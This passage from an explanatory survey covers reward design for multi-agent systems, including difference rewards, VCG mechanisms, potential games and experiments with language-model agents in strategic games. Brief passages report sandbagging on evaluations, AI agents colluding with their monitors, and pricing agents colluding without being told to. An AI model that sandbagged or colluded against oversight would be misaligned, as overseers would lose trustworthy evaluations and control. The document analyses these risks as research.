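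Because the agent can't affect the subtracted term, the designer can choose it freely. Setting it to zero gives every agent the whole objective as its reward. Wolpert and Tumer called the version with a default action the "wonderful life" utility, after Frank Capra's film about a man who sees the world as if he had never existed. Unlike the film, their calculation holds everyone else's actions fixed, so the designer doesn't have to simulate how others would have reacted to the agent's absence.

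### The two roads with a toll

In the earlier example, nine or ten of the ten selfish drivers take the variable road, although total delay is lowest when five do. Suppose each driver's default is to stay at home. A driver who takes the fixed road adds 10 minutes to the total delay. One of k drivers on the variable road adds k² − (k − 1)² = 2k − 1 minutes, of which k are the driver's own and k − 1 fall on the others. Drivers already bear their own delay, so a toll worth k − 1 minutes would make them bear all the delay they add.

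With this toll, the variable road costs each driver 2k − 1. A fifth driver would face a cost of 9, less than the 10 minutes on the fixed road, but a sixth would face 11, so exactly five drivers use the variable road.

| Drivers on the variable road (k) | Toll | Cost to each of them, with toll | Potential | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 7 | 76 | 76 |
| 5 | 4 | 9 | 75 | 75 |
| 6 | 5 | 11 | 76 | 76 |
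| 9 | 8 | 17 | 91 | 91 |

The last two columns agree because the variable road now contributes 1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2k − 1) to Rosenthal's potential, and this sum is k², the total delay on that road.

### Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments

Economists arrived at the same identity while designing auctions and ways to pay for public goods. In the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, named after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, each participant reports what every possible outcome is worth to them. The mechanism chooses the outcome with the highest total reported value. Participant i then pays

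pᵢ = Aᵢ − (the others' reported value for the chosen outcome),

where Aᵢ is the highest total value the others could have had without i. The payment is the loss that i's presence causes them. After paying, i is left with

(i's value for the outcome) + (the others' reported value for it) − Aᵢ.

If the others are honest, the first two terms add up to total value, which is the designer's objective. Aᵢ doesn't depend on what i reports. This is a difference reward, except that in Aᵢ the others settle on a new best outcome without i, while in Dᵢ their actions stay fixed.

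For a single item, VCG is the second-price auction. With bids of 10 and 8, the winner pays 8 and gains 2, which is the total value with the winner present minus the total value without them.

*The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* uses the formula to prove that honesty is best for each participant, whatever the others report. The mechanism maximizes the sum of participant i's reported value and the others' reported value. If i reports honestly, this sum equals i's own payoff plus a constant, so lying can't increase i's payoff. The paper also proves that, under weak assumptions, VCG is the only mechanism of this kind that makes honesty best for everyone, always maximizes total value and involves no payments by or to losing bidders.

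### Why not give every agent the whole objective?

Giving every agent G as its reward would be simpler and would also make G the potential. Wolpert and Tumer object that agents learn poorly from such a reward. In a large group, an agent's reward would vary mostly because of what the others did, which would hide the effect of its own action.

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, tested this on a version of the economist Brian Arthur's bar problem. Every week, each of 168 agents chooses one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with y visitors is worth y·e^(−y/6) to the designer. This value peaks at about 2.2 with six visitors and falls to 0.44 with 24. There are far too many agents for seven good nights, so the best plan sends 6 agents to each of six nights and the other 132 to the seventh.

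The agents learned from one of three rewards: the whole objective, the difference reward with staying away as the default, or an equal share of the value of the night they attended. The results below are from week 2,000 of a typical run with all nights equally important.

| Reward | Weekly value to the designer | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | 13.05 | 6 on each of six nights, 132 on the other |
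| Whole objective | 6.01 | Somewhere in between |
| Equal share | 3.25 | Spread evenly over the week |

Agents rewarded with the whole objective eventually found the best plan, but they took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as with the difference reward. When only one night counted, they took 1,250 weeks, five times as long as with the difference reward. Rewarding agents with the whole objective worked well when there were few of them.

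The equal shares failed for a different reason. They add up to exactly the designer's objective, so social welfare is the same function as that objective, but this function is not the potential. An agent on a night with y visitors gets e^(−y/6), so it always prefers the emptiest night. Agents therefore leave the crowded night for the good ones until all seven are equally bad. Under the difference reward, an agent on the crowded night gets about 0 and would get −0.03 by joining six others on another night, so it stays.

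The choice of the subtracted term also matters. In *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, Tumer and Wolpert had agents decide which of many faulty sensors to combine so that their errors canceled out. Subtracting the average of G over the agent's own possible actions worked best, and its advantage over a simple search grew with the number of sensors, reaching up to twentyfold with 1,000. Using a fixed default instead of the average made the calculation easier but benefited much less from extra sensors. *Avoiding Braess' Paradox through Collective Intelligence* reports that, in simulated networks, shortest-path routing had costs up to 32% higher than routing based on Wolpert and Tumer's theory.

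Developers now use the same idea to train teams of language models. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) says that a shared reward can encourage free-riding. Its method compares the team's result with what it would have been without one of the agents. The method often helped on mathematics problems, though the gains varied between models and datasets. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) says that such comparisons require either rerunning the task or modeling what would have happened.

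In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) replace one agent's message with alternatives it might have written, let the rest of the team finish, and compare the average results. In a two-agent team, their ranking of the alternatives had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference based on more reruns, compared with 0.29 for a model trained to predict the results. With training on these comparisons, the team scored about 8 points higher on the MATH500 benchmark than with the stronger of two rival methods. The comparison is exact, apart from sampling noise, only if the team's written record includes everything that affects what happens next.

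Chen and colleagues also found that deleting an agent gives a biased estimate of the value of its message, because the other agents then read something they would never normally see. But the bias is the same for every message the agent could have sent at that point, so it doesn't change how those messages rank, as the algebra of difference rewards would suggest. It distorts only comparisons of credit between agents or between different points in the task.

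### Good rewards, bad equilibria

Selfish moves now increase the designer's objective, but the agents can still get stuck at a local maximum, as the two agents using file format B did.

Tolls can even keep drivers on slow routes they would otherwise leave. Suppose two drivers each have a direct road that takes k minutes when k drivers use it. Each can also take a detour along the other's direct road and then a private lane that takes 2 minutes. If both go direct, each needs 1 minute. If both take detours, each needs 3. Without tolls, one driver would switch to the direct road, which takes 2 minutes when shared with the other driver, and the other would then go direct too. Now add a toll equal to the delay each driver imposes on the other. The first driver to switch would delay the other by 1 minute, so the trip would take 2 minutes plus a toll worth 1, which is no better than the 3-minute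 detour. Neither driver gains by switching alone, so they may stay on their detours and spend 6 minutes in total instead of 2.

Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games*, calculated how bad such traps can get. They use the price of anarchy, which for roads is the ratio of total delay in the worst equilibrium to the lowest possible total delay. When each road's delay grows linearly with traffic, the worst ratio in any network is 2.50 without tolls and 3.00 with tolls equal to the delay each driver imposes on others, even though those tolls always make the best outcome an equilibrium. The problem arises because each driver is large enough to affect the delay on a road. If traffic is instead a continuous flow, the same kind of toll makes every equilibrium optimal, as *Learning Optimal Tax Design in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2024) explains.

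One answer is to choose rewards by how good their worst equilibrium is, instead of their best. *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden, 2018) shows how to find such rewards with a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve quickly. In the road networks, the best tolls that use only information about each road lower the worst ratio to 2.012. But the potential then no longer matches total delay, so to get the best guarantee against traps, the designer has to give these drivers an implicit objective that differs from the intended one.

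This conflict doesn't arise in every problem. *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games* (Singh and Brown, 2026) reports that when agents choose which sites to cover and the objective is the total value of the covered sites, rewarding each agent for the value it adds gives the best worst-case guarantee for many patterns of communication.

*On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (Hill, Collins and Brown, 2026) proves that in any game that reaches the worst possible ratio, every agent is indifferent between its equilibrium action and its action in the best outcome, so the worst traps are also easy to leave. The two drivers are an example, since either choice takes them 3 minutes. But agents can strictly prefer to stay in a trap that is nearly as bad. If the private lanes took 1.9 minutes, both drivers would prefer their detours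 by a tenth of a minute, and total delay would still be 2.9 times the minimum.

Log-linear learning would still favor the designer's best outcome in the long run, though this could take a very long time. When actions vary continuously, the learning methods in *Stochastic Learning in Potential Games* (Tatarenko, 2018) guarantee only a local maximum.

### Payments that don't balance

The five drivers on the variable road pay tolls of 4 each, or 20 in total. Suppose the road authority refunds this equally to all ten drivers, giving each 2 back. If a sixth driver joined the variable road, the tolls would bring in 30 and each driver would get 3 back. The sixth driver's net total would be 11 − 3 = 8, the same as the 10 − 2 = 8 from staying away. The refund has weakened the incentive to stay away, so six drivers on the variable road is now an equilibrium too.

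VCG payments can also leave a deficit. If a seller can supply an item for 6 and a buyer values it at 10, the buyer pays 6 and the seller receives 10, so someone else has to provide the missing 4. Vickrey regarded this need for a subsidy as the basic drawback of his scheme in two-sided markets.

Auctions can also have the opposite problem and raise too little. In an example from Ausubel and Milgrom, one bidder offers $2 billion for a pair of radio licenses, and two others each offer $2 billion for a single license. The two single-license bidders win and pay nothing, because removing either one would not increase the value the remaining bidders get. Ausubel and Milgrom consider this decisive against VCG for most practical uses.

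Economists have found efficient mechanisms whose payments balance, and *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) lists one for participants whose preferences change over time. These mechanisms generally offer a weaker guarantee than VCG, since honesty may be a participant's best choice only if the others are honest too. The problem is simpler for AI agents because a designer can raise an agent's reward without paying anyone, as Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) point out in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*. This seems right for rewards used in training, but an agent that trades for its owner still deals in real money.

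### What the designer doesn't know

A designer who knows the best outcome can impose it. Usually, though, the participants have information the designer lacks, and they may not want to share it. Maskin gives the example of an energy authority that must choose one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob. The authority wants a fuel that both rank first or second, but doesn't know which of two states the world is in.

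| State | Alice's ranking | Bob's ranking | Authority's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gas, oil, coal, nuclear | Nuclear, oil, coal, gas | Oil |
| 2 | Nuclear, gas, coal, oil | Oil, gas, coal, nuclear | Gas |

If the authority just asks which state holds, Bob always says state 1 and Alice always says state 2, because she prefers gas to oil in both states. The authority can instead have Alice choose a row and Bob a column in this table.

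| | Bob chooses left | Bob chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice chooses top | Oil | Coal |
| Alice chooses bottom | Nuclear | Gas |

In state 1, Bob does best by choosing left whatever Alice does, and Alice then prefers oil to nuclear power. In state 2, Alice does best by choosing bottom, and Bob then prefers gas. The authority gets the right fuel in both states without learning which state it is in.

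Wolpert and Tumer thought that artificial agents would make such devices unnecessary, because the designer controls their entire "psychology". That works for a simple program that pursues whatever reward its designer wrote, but it is less convincing for large models, whose preferences emerge from training. Bergemann and colleagues assume that the designer knows neither what an agent wants nor what it can do.

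One of their examples is sandbagging, in which a capable agent deliberately does badly on an evaluation. The designer uses the results to decide what the agent may do. In their simplified model, if more capable agents have preferences closer to the designer's, the designer can do as well as if it knew everything about the agent. If their preferences are further from the designer's, the evaluation is useless, and the designer can do no better than give every agent the same permissions.

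A designer can also use agents' reports to check one another. Suppose each of two agents privately sees H or L. Half the time both see H, and otherwise one of them, chosen at random, sees L. An agent that sees L knows that the other saw H, while an agent that sees H gives this a probability of only 2/3. The designer scores each report by how well the beliefs of an agent that saw the reported signal predict the other agent's report. If the other agent is honest, an agent that saw H expects a score of 5/9 for honesty and 3/9 for lying, and one that saw L expects 1 for honesty and 7/9 for lying. Multiplying the scores by a large enough number makes honesty outweigh anything the agent could gain by lying. The designer must know what each type of agent believes about the others, which may be hard to find out for a real model.

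A designer who can't set a model's rewards can still describe incentives to it. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) added descriptions of five standard mechanisms to prompts about 1,535 strategic scenarios. The six language models tested then chose the socially best outcome more often, with gains of 4 to 31 percentage points depending on the model. The models received no actual payments, so these gains measure their response to described incentives.

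### Agents that act together

These guarantees all assume that only one agent changes its action or report at a time. In the scoring example, honest agents average 2/3. If both agreed to always report H, they would average 7/9 and the designer would learn nothing. Either could do even better by breaking the agreement and reporting L, so they would need some way to enforce it.

VCG is also vulnerable to collusion and to bidders who use false names. In another of Ausubel and Milgrom's examples, two bidders each value a license at $0.5 billion and should lose to a rival who offers $2 billion for the pair. If each instead bids $2 billion for one license, both win and pay nothing. A single bidder could do the same under two names. These weaknesses disappear if every bidder treats the items as substitutes, but return if even one bidder wants only the pair.

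Difference rewards create a similar temptation. Suppose two agents store a file for a designer, who values it at 10 if at least one agent keeps a full copy. If both keep one, losing either copy would change nothing, so each agent's reward is 0. If they agree to keep half each, the file is slower to retrieve and worth only 9, but losing either half would make it worthless, so each agent's reward rises to 9. Rewarding both agents with the whole objective would remove the temptation, because they could then gain only by making the designer better off. Difference rewards can therefore give agents a clearer learning signal than the whole objective does, but protect less well against collusion.

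The designers' answer is least developed for collusion. UK AISI lists preventing collusion between AI agents and the systems that monitor them as an open problem. It notes that AI agents may be able to show each other their code or reasoning, which would make their promises more credible than those of human conspirators. Agents may not need to make promises at all. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* reports that language models have set prices above competitive levels without being told to collude.

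### Objectives that are hard to write down

Everything so far assumes that the designer starts with an objective. Wolpert and Tumer accept that designers must be able to rank all possible histories of the system before they begin. For a national economy, they suggest average gross domestic product as one possible world utility. That measure is easy to write down, but few people would want an economy to maximize it at the expense of everything else.

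Mechanism designers can reply that choosing the objective first requires less knowledge than it seems to. The energy authority didn't need to know which fuel was best, only how the best fuel depended on what Alice and Bob wanted. If people's preferences contain the missing information, the mechanism can reveal it. But this doesn't help a designer who is unsure how to weigh those preferences, or who has forgotten something that none of the participants care about.

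Some goals can't be guaranteed even when the designer states them precisely. Maskin changes the example so that in state 2 Alice still ranks gas first and oil second, but now puts nuclear power above coal. Bob's ranking is the same as in state 1. The authority wants oil in state 1 and nuclear power in state 2. Suppose some mechanism has an equilibrium that leads to oil in state 1. In both states, gas is the only fuel Alice prefers to oil, so if she couldn't gain by deviating in state 1, she can't in state 2 either. Neither can Bob, whose preferences haven't changed. So oil is also an equilibrium outcome in state 2, and no mechanism can guarantee the authority what it wants.

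## Do learning agents and language models behave as the theory predicts?

The three views lead to different predictions about how a group of agents will behave. If the agents share a potential function, their joint behavior should climb it and stop at a peak. If most groups have no such function, agents should often cycle. If a group's behavior depends on the rewards its designer sets, changing those rewards should shift that behavior in a direction the designer can predict.

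The theory assumes that agents pursue their payoffs. A learning agent does so because training adjusts it to raise its reward. A language model usually just gets a description of the payoffs in its prompt, and other parts of the prompt may also affect what it does.

### Learning programs

The first prediction holds up well for learning programs in potential games if the programs don't change their strategies too fast. As *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025) points out, the slope of each agent's payoff with respect to its own strategy is also the slope of the potential with respect to that strategy. If every agent takes a small step up its own slope, the potential rises slightly. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) cites similar convergence proofs for games that unfold over many steps.

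Large steps can spoil this, as Cournot competition shows. Suppose each firm i produces xᵢ and earns 15 minus the total output on every unit it sells. The game has the exact potential

P = 15 Σᵢ xᵢ − Σᵢ xᵢ² − Σᵢ﹤ⱼ xᵢxⱼ.

A group that never settles may still have a potential. With three firms, P peaks at about 84 when each produces 3.75. If all three start at 5, each would do best to cut its output to 2.5 if the others stayed at 5. But if all three cut at once, each then does best to go back to 5. They alternate between 5 and 2.5 forever, and P is 75 at both. If each firm moved only halfway to its best output, they would reach the peak in one step. Learning in routing games, which also have potentials, can become chaotic, according to research that *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026) cites.

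### Language models as Cournot firms

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had copies of Google's Gemini Pro play the same Cournot game with two firms. The potential and the joint payoff then differ only in their last terms:

- potential: 15(x₁ + x₂) − x₁² − x₂² − x₁x₂
- joint payoff: 15(x₁ + x₂) − x₁² − x₂² − 2x₁x₂

Each firm loses x₁x₂ because the other's output lowers the price. The joint payoff subtracts this loss twice, once for each firm, while the potential subtracts it once. The potential therefore peaks at a higher output than the joint payoff, at 5 per firm (the Nash equilibrium) rather than 3.75. *Institutional AI* (2026) notes that Nash output typically lies between the joint-profit maximum and perfect competition. Here total output is 7.5 at the joint-profit maximum, 10 in equilibrium and 15 under perfect competition.

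The agents started at the equilibrium and left it.

| Stage of play | Outputs (agent 1, agent 2) | Potential | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 5, 5 | 75.0 | 50.0 |
| Round 2 | 4, 5 | 74.0 | 54.0 |
| Agent 2 responds | 3.75, 4 | 71.2 | 56.2 |
| Round 5 | 3.75, 3.75 | 70.3 | 56.3 |

The potential fell at every stage. Agent 1's first cut lowered its own payoff from 25 to 24 and raised agent 2's from 25 to 30. This looks like the temporary loss that, in the file-format example, would have been evidence of a goal in the stronger sense.

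But the agents' cooperation could also be selfish. This potential describes a single round, while the agents were trying to maximize their total payoff over several, and a cut in output can raise that total if the other agent follows. When the researchers made one agent's partner jump to 5.625, the agent raised its own output to 5, slightly above its best response, giving up a little payoff to punish the partner. It went back to 3.75 once the partner backed down. Agents that cared about the joint payoff for its own sake would also have had no reason to stop cooperating near the end of the game, but cooperation faded then. One agent rose to 4.5 in round 9, and in the last round an agent played 5.25, the best response to 4.5.

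The agents' behavior depended heavily on the prompt. When Yao and colleagues told agents to maximize their payoff in the current round only, the agents converged to the Nash equilibrium, as the potential predicts. When told only to maximize their total payoff over all rounds, agents changed their actions slowly, and where they ended up depended on where they had started. The researchers then wrote a prompt to encourage cooperation.

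The paper illustrates that prompt with its second game, in which agents bid for shares of a resource. Each agent values the whole resource at 2, gets a share proportional to its bid and pays its bid. With two agents, both bid 0.5 in equilibrium and end up with 0.5 each. If both bid 0.1, they get the same shares and end up with 0.9 each. The prompt included an explanation that lower bids would benefit everyone, and advice to signal cooperation, match low bids and punish high ones. The agents cooperated, but this is weak evidence of what they would do without the advice.

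Yao and colleagues describe the results with a model in which each agent maximizes its own payoff plus θ times its estimate of the others' payoffs, minus a penalty for differences between the agents' actions. If both Cournot agents had the same θ and no penalty, they would share a potential whose last term is −(1 + θ)x₁x₂. This potential would still be an implicit objective for the group, but it would depend on how much weight each agent gave the other's payoff, with θ = 0 giving the ordinary potential and θ = 1 the joint payoff.

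But the fitted θ kept changing. In round 2 it was 0.4 for agent 1 and 0 for agent 2, so the agents did not share an exact potential. The researchers calculated θ from each move, so many different moves would also have fitted some value of θ. They derived their rules for how θ changes from the same games and the agents' written reasoning. A more convincing test would be to predict moves in new games.

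Cooperation also had limits. When one agent valued output much more than the other, both abruptly switched to roughly their best responses. With more than two agents, play became erratic when each agent could see only the total of everyone's actions, even though that total is all an agent needs to work out its own payoff.

In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) found similar restraint in agents that learned about the market only from its results. Their agents, some of which ran on the older GPT-4, produced less than the Nash output, and prices sometimes reached twice the Nash level. The restraint doesn't seem to come from a lack of skill, because the agents played close to optimally against opponents that always chose the Nash output or always best-responded. Such restraint may not last in larger groups. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), three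 patient pricing agents raised prices by 36%, but five raised them by only 3%.

### The same payoffs, different behavior

Language models can also behave differently when only the presentation of the game changes. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) had 18 agents repeatedly choose routes through a small road network. This is a congestion game, so it has a potential, and people who play it repeatedly approach equilibrium.

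The researchers described the history of play to the agents in eight ways while keeping the payoffs the same. Agents came closer to equilibrium and switched routes less when they read a summary instead of a full transcript. It also helped to tell them their regret (how much better the best route would have been) instead of their payoff. Telling them less about what others had done also made play more stable. Some other descriptions led to large departures from equilibrium or unstable play. None of the three views predicts this, since they all start from the payoffs. A designer who sets the right rewards for language models may still get the wrong behavior because of how the results are presented in the prompt.

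Games without a pure equilibrium seem even harder. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) reports that agents guided only by prompts have trouble settling when an equilibrium requires them to randomize. This fits the view that groups of agents cycle or wander in such games, but agents that are bad at randomizing would produce the same result.

More recent models can depart from equilibrium in a way that helps nobody. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tested several in a collective-risk game. Each player starts with 40 units and can pay into a common fund. If the fund misses its target, there is a probability p that players lose whatever they have left. Reaching the target in equilibrium leaves each player with 20, while paying nothing leaves an average of 40(1 − p). If p is 0.2, that average is 32, so the group does better by letting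 the fund fail. Whenever p is below 0.5, paying nothing is the only equilibrium.

The models paid anyway. When p was below 0.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Grok 4.20 and Qwen3-235B, each playing against copies of itself, ended every game worse off than if nobody had paid. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 80% of its games. When p was between 0.5 and 1, Haiku and Flash-Lite never did worse than the worst equilibrium, but Grok did in 93% of its games because it overpaid. Leaving the equilibrium raised the joint payoff in the Cournot game but lowered it here, so a general tendency to maximize the joint payoff can't explain both results, though a habit of cooperating might.

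Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, reaches a more favorable conclusion. Kang proves that if agents form beliefs about their opponents by Bayesian updating, then sample one of those beliefs and act on it, their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of an infinitely repeated game. Kang also evaluates the theory in five repeated games. The theorem need not conflict with the cooperation that Yao and colleagues observed, because infinitely repeated games usually have many equilibria, including cooperative ones in which agents punish defectors. But it doesn't imply that agents increase the potential of the single-round game.

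### Groups that exchange opinions

The largest test of a shared function involves no payoffs. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) had about 10,000 groups of language-model agents discuss a question, then looked for one function that would describe how the agents' opinions changed.

Most groups had 32 agents running on the same small model: GPT-4o-mini, Gemma-3n-E4B, Qwen3.5-9B or Llama-3.1-8B. They discussed either a mathematics problem with two possible answers or a political statement to agree or disagree with. Each agent played a different person when discussing a political statement, and saw the worked solution to a different problem when discussing mathematics. Ties between agents were friendly or unfriendly, and the prompt grouped incoming messages by whether the agent tended to agree or disagree with their source. In each of eight rounds, all the agents read their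 messages, gave a new answer and wrote two sentences defending it.

Let sᵢ be +1 or −1 depending on agent i's answer. The fitted rule gives each agent a score,

hᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼsⱼ + gᵢ,

and a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−hᵢ)) of choosing +1 next. Here gᵢ is the agent's own leaning on the question, and wᵢⱼ has one value for friendly ties, another for unfriendly ties, and is zero for agents who don't communicate. (El and colleagues write the two weights as combinations of three coefficients, which gives an equivalent rule.) The corresponding energy function is

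E(s) = −½ Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ − Σᵢ gᵢsᵢ.

If agent i switches from −1 to +1 while the others keep their answers, E falls by 2hᵢ. Agents therefore tend to choose the answer with lower energy. This is log-linear learning, the model of noisy choice described earlier, with −E as the potential.

The researchers first tried a version in which unfriendly ties repel as strongly as friendly ties attract. For some models, this version predicted little better than chance, because the agents did not treat unfriendly sources as opponents. For GPT-4o-mini on mathematics, the fitted weights are 3.03 for a friendly tie and 0.18 for an unfriendly one. With these weights, an otherwise undecided agent has a 95% chance of choosing answer A after hearing it from one friendly neighbor, and a 54% chance after hearing it from one unfriendly neighbor. The function that describes the group therefore differs from the one its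 prompts would suggest.

El and colleagues fitted the rule on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. Agents seldom changed their answers, so the researchers used a score that weights changed and unchanged answers equally. Predicting that no agent will change its answer in the next round scores 50. The table shows results on random networks that were not used to fit the rule. The best simple alternative was usually a rule in which agents follow the average opinion of the whole group.

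| Question and model | Next round: fitted rule | Next round: best simple alternative | All eight rounds: fitted rule | All eight rounds: best simple alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics, GPT-4o-mini | 86 | 59 | 77 | 64 |
| Politics, Gemma | 75 | 68 | 67 | 66 |
| Politics, Qwen | 79 | 66 | 69 | 66 |
| Politics, Llama | 81 | 54 | 70 | 62 |
| Mathematics, GPT-4o-mini | 85 | 65 | 66 | 56 |
| Mathematics, Gemma | 81 | 73 | 68 | 68 |
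| Mathematics, Qwen | 85 | 73 | 64 | 61 |
| Mathematics, Llama | 76 | 65 | 61 | 61 |

The rule is clearly better at predicting the next round. Its advantage is smaller for predicting the whole discussion from the opening opinions, and it nearly vanishes for Gemma and for Llama on mathematics. Part of the difficulty is chance, since identical groups often reached different outcomes when the researchers reran them. The rule did better at predicting how often each kind of outcome would occur.

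The rule from random networks also worked on new kinds of network. Using GPT-4o-mini, the researchers tested it on square and triangular grids and on networks with a simpler mathematical structure. It scored 85 to 98 for the next round and 60 to 89 for the whole discussion.

On mathematics, incorrect majorities became correct more often than correct ones became incorrect. On politics, three of the four models drifted to the right without being prompted to do so. The share of groups with a right-leaning majority rose from 75% to 96% for Gemma, from 52% to 67% for Qwen and from 30% to 37% for GPT-4o-mini, while Llama stayed near 53%. Discussion can amplify an opening majority, but that can't fully explain the drift, because most GPT-4o-mini groups started on the left. The political test used twelve statements, and agreeing was the right-leaning answer for half of them. Llama instead drifted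 away from one of the two answer labels, whatever the labels stood for, and the share of its groups favoring that label fell from 39% to 16%.

To test stronger models, El and colleagues ran groups of 64 agents, half on GPT-5.6-sol and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In predicting the next round, the rule scored 82 on politics and 80 on mathematics, about as well as with the small models. In predicting whole discussions of mathematics, it scored 67, lower than the 71 scored by the rule that ignores the network. This test used one network and one run per question.

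The task was also artificial for all the models. The researchers kept only questions on which the agents' answers varied a lot, and the mathematics prompt asked for a gut answer without working. A model that could solve the problem would presumably be less likely to follow its neighbors.

### Whether one energy function is enough

Every tie in the experiment had the same label in both directions, and the fitted rule gives all agents the same weights, so wᵢⱼ always equals wⱼᵢ. The good fit therefore does not prove that the agents influence each other equally. A harder test would have agent 1 treat agent 2 as a friend while agent 2 treats agent 1 as an opponent. If opponents repel, agent 1 would try to match agent 2 while agent 2 tries to differ, as in matching pennies. El and colleagues also assumed an energy function and fitted it, whereas *Detailed balance in large language model-driven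 agents* (2025) tests for detailed balance directly.

One of their own findings seems to break the symmetry. On mathematics, agents with the correct answer influenced their neighbors more than agents with the wrong one. For GPT-4o-mini, a friendly neighbor has a weight of 3.22 when correct and 2.91 when wrong. Two neighbors who disagree therefore influence each other unequally.

The energy function survives this. Let y be the correct answer, +1 or −1. The neighbor's pull is 3.22y if it is correct and −2.91y if it is wrong, and both cases fit the formula

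3.065sⱼ + 0.155y.

The first term is an ordinary pull between two agents, equally strong in both directions. The second is a constant push toward the correct answer, which has the same effect as changing the agent's own leaning gᵢ, so the energy function only needs an extra term that rewards correct answers. If some agents pulled harder because of who they were, as recognized experts might, wᵢⱼ and wⱼᵢ would differ and there would be no exact potential, although an ordinal one might remain.

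Simultaneous updates are another complication, because two friendly agents who disagree can keep swapping answers, just as the two agents could keep swapping file formats. In the experiment, agents that changed sides more than twice in eight rounds were the second most common kind in most settings, after those that never changed. These agents may look like evidence of cycling incentives, but with equal influence there is still a function that falls. Suppose there is no noise, so each agent always takes the side that its score favors. Then consider

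L(t) = −Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼsᵢ(t)sⱼ(t−1) − Σᵢ gᵢ[sᵢ(t) + sᵢ(t−1)],

which depends on two successive rounds. From one round to the next it changes by −Σᵢ hᵢ(t)[sᵢ(t+1) − sᵢ(t−1)]. Since sᵢ(t+1) has the same sign as hᵢ(t), L can never rise. The group must end up either repeating the same answers or alternating between two sets of answers.

A longer cycle, such as the four-step one in matching pennies, would be evidence against equal influence. Counting how often agents change sides doesn't distinguish the two cases, and noise makes them harder to tell apart.

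El and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini agents update one at a time, as the theory assumes. Each agent reconsidered its answer at random times, on average once every two rounds. A version of their rule correctly predicted 79% to 80% of answers on politics and 65% to 66% on mathematics. Predicting that no agent would change its answer was only one or two percentage points less accurate. So the evidence is weakest in the setting where the theory applies most directly.

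### Predicting a group from one agent

El and colleagues needed recordings of whole groups to fit their rule. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) asked whether measurements of a single agent are enough. They simulated networks of 1,000 agents deciding whether to share a political post, all running on the small model mistral:7b. The prompt described a social media user who wants to maximize engagement, and stated how many accounts the user followed and how many of those supported the post. A few agents shared the post at the start. The others decided when a contact shared it, and reconsidered each time another contact did.

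The researchers measured f(m, k), the probability that an agent shares a post when m of its k contacts have shared it, by asking the model 200 times for each combination. The probability depended on more than the proportion m/k. An agent that saw 2 of 10 contacts share a post shared it at most 1% of the time, but one that saw 20 of 100 shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. The content mattered most for agents with few contacts. If one of three contacts had shared, the probability was 82% for a post about gun rights and at most 23% for the other three posts.

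An agent that declines to share gets more chances later. If its probabilities of sharing at the first three exposures are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the chance that it has shared by the third is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. Baumann and Starnini show that this process is equivalent to giving each agent a hidden random threshold θᵢ and having it share once θᵢ of its contacts have shared.

These thresholds give a potential function, although the paper doesn't write one down. It is the number of ties between agents who have shared, minus θᵢ − ½ for each of those agents. When an agent with m sharing contacts also shares, the function changes by m − θᵢ + ½, which is positive exactly when m has reached the agent's threshold, θᵢ. For example, an agent with a threshold of 2 adds 0.5 if two contacts have shared, but would subtract 0.5 if only one had. Every share therefore raises the function, and the cascade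 stops when no single further share would raise it. A much larger cascade might give the function a far higher value, but the group can't reach it unless enough agents share at the start. The function is specific to one run because it depends on the thresholds the agents draw.

Predictions based on f(m, k) closely matched the full simulations, including how many agents had to share a post at the start for it to reach at least half of the network. Baumann and Starnini acknowledge that this match was almost guaranteed, because the agents had no memory and saw only the post, m and k. One post about defunding the police spread slightly earlier than predicted, though.

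Predictions were less accurate when the researchers averaged the responses of agents with different numbers of contacts, so that only the proportion m/k mattered. In networks where a few agents have very many contacts, the averaged responses predicted that a tiny number of initial sharers would set off a huge cascade. The full measurements predicted that this would take 4% to 13% of agents. Across different numbers of initial sharers, the mean error from averaging was 17 to 38 percentage points in the final size of the cascade. For the gun-rights post on a sparse network, the averaged responses instead failed to predict a cascade that reached most of the agents. The error disappeared when every agent had the same number of contacts.

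The error depends on which agents a cascade reaches and how they respond to the particular post, so no single correction factor would fix it. Measuring everything took about two million queries per post, and agents with memories or different personalities would need more. Baumann and Starnini tested one model with one prompt and four posts.

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) proposes a more general rule for when a simple fitted model can replace the language model. The replacement works if every agent responds to the same global signal, such as the inflation rate, and its error then shrinks as the group grows. The error may not shrink if agents respond to their own neighbors or communities.

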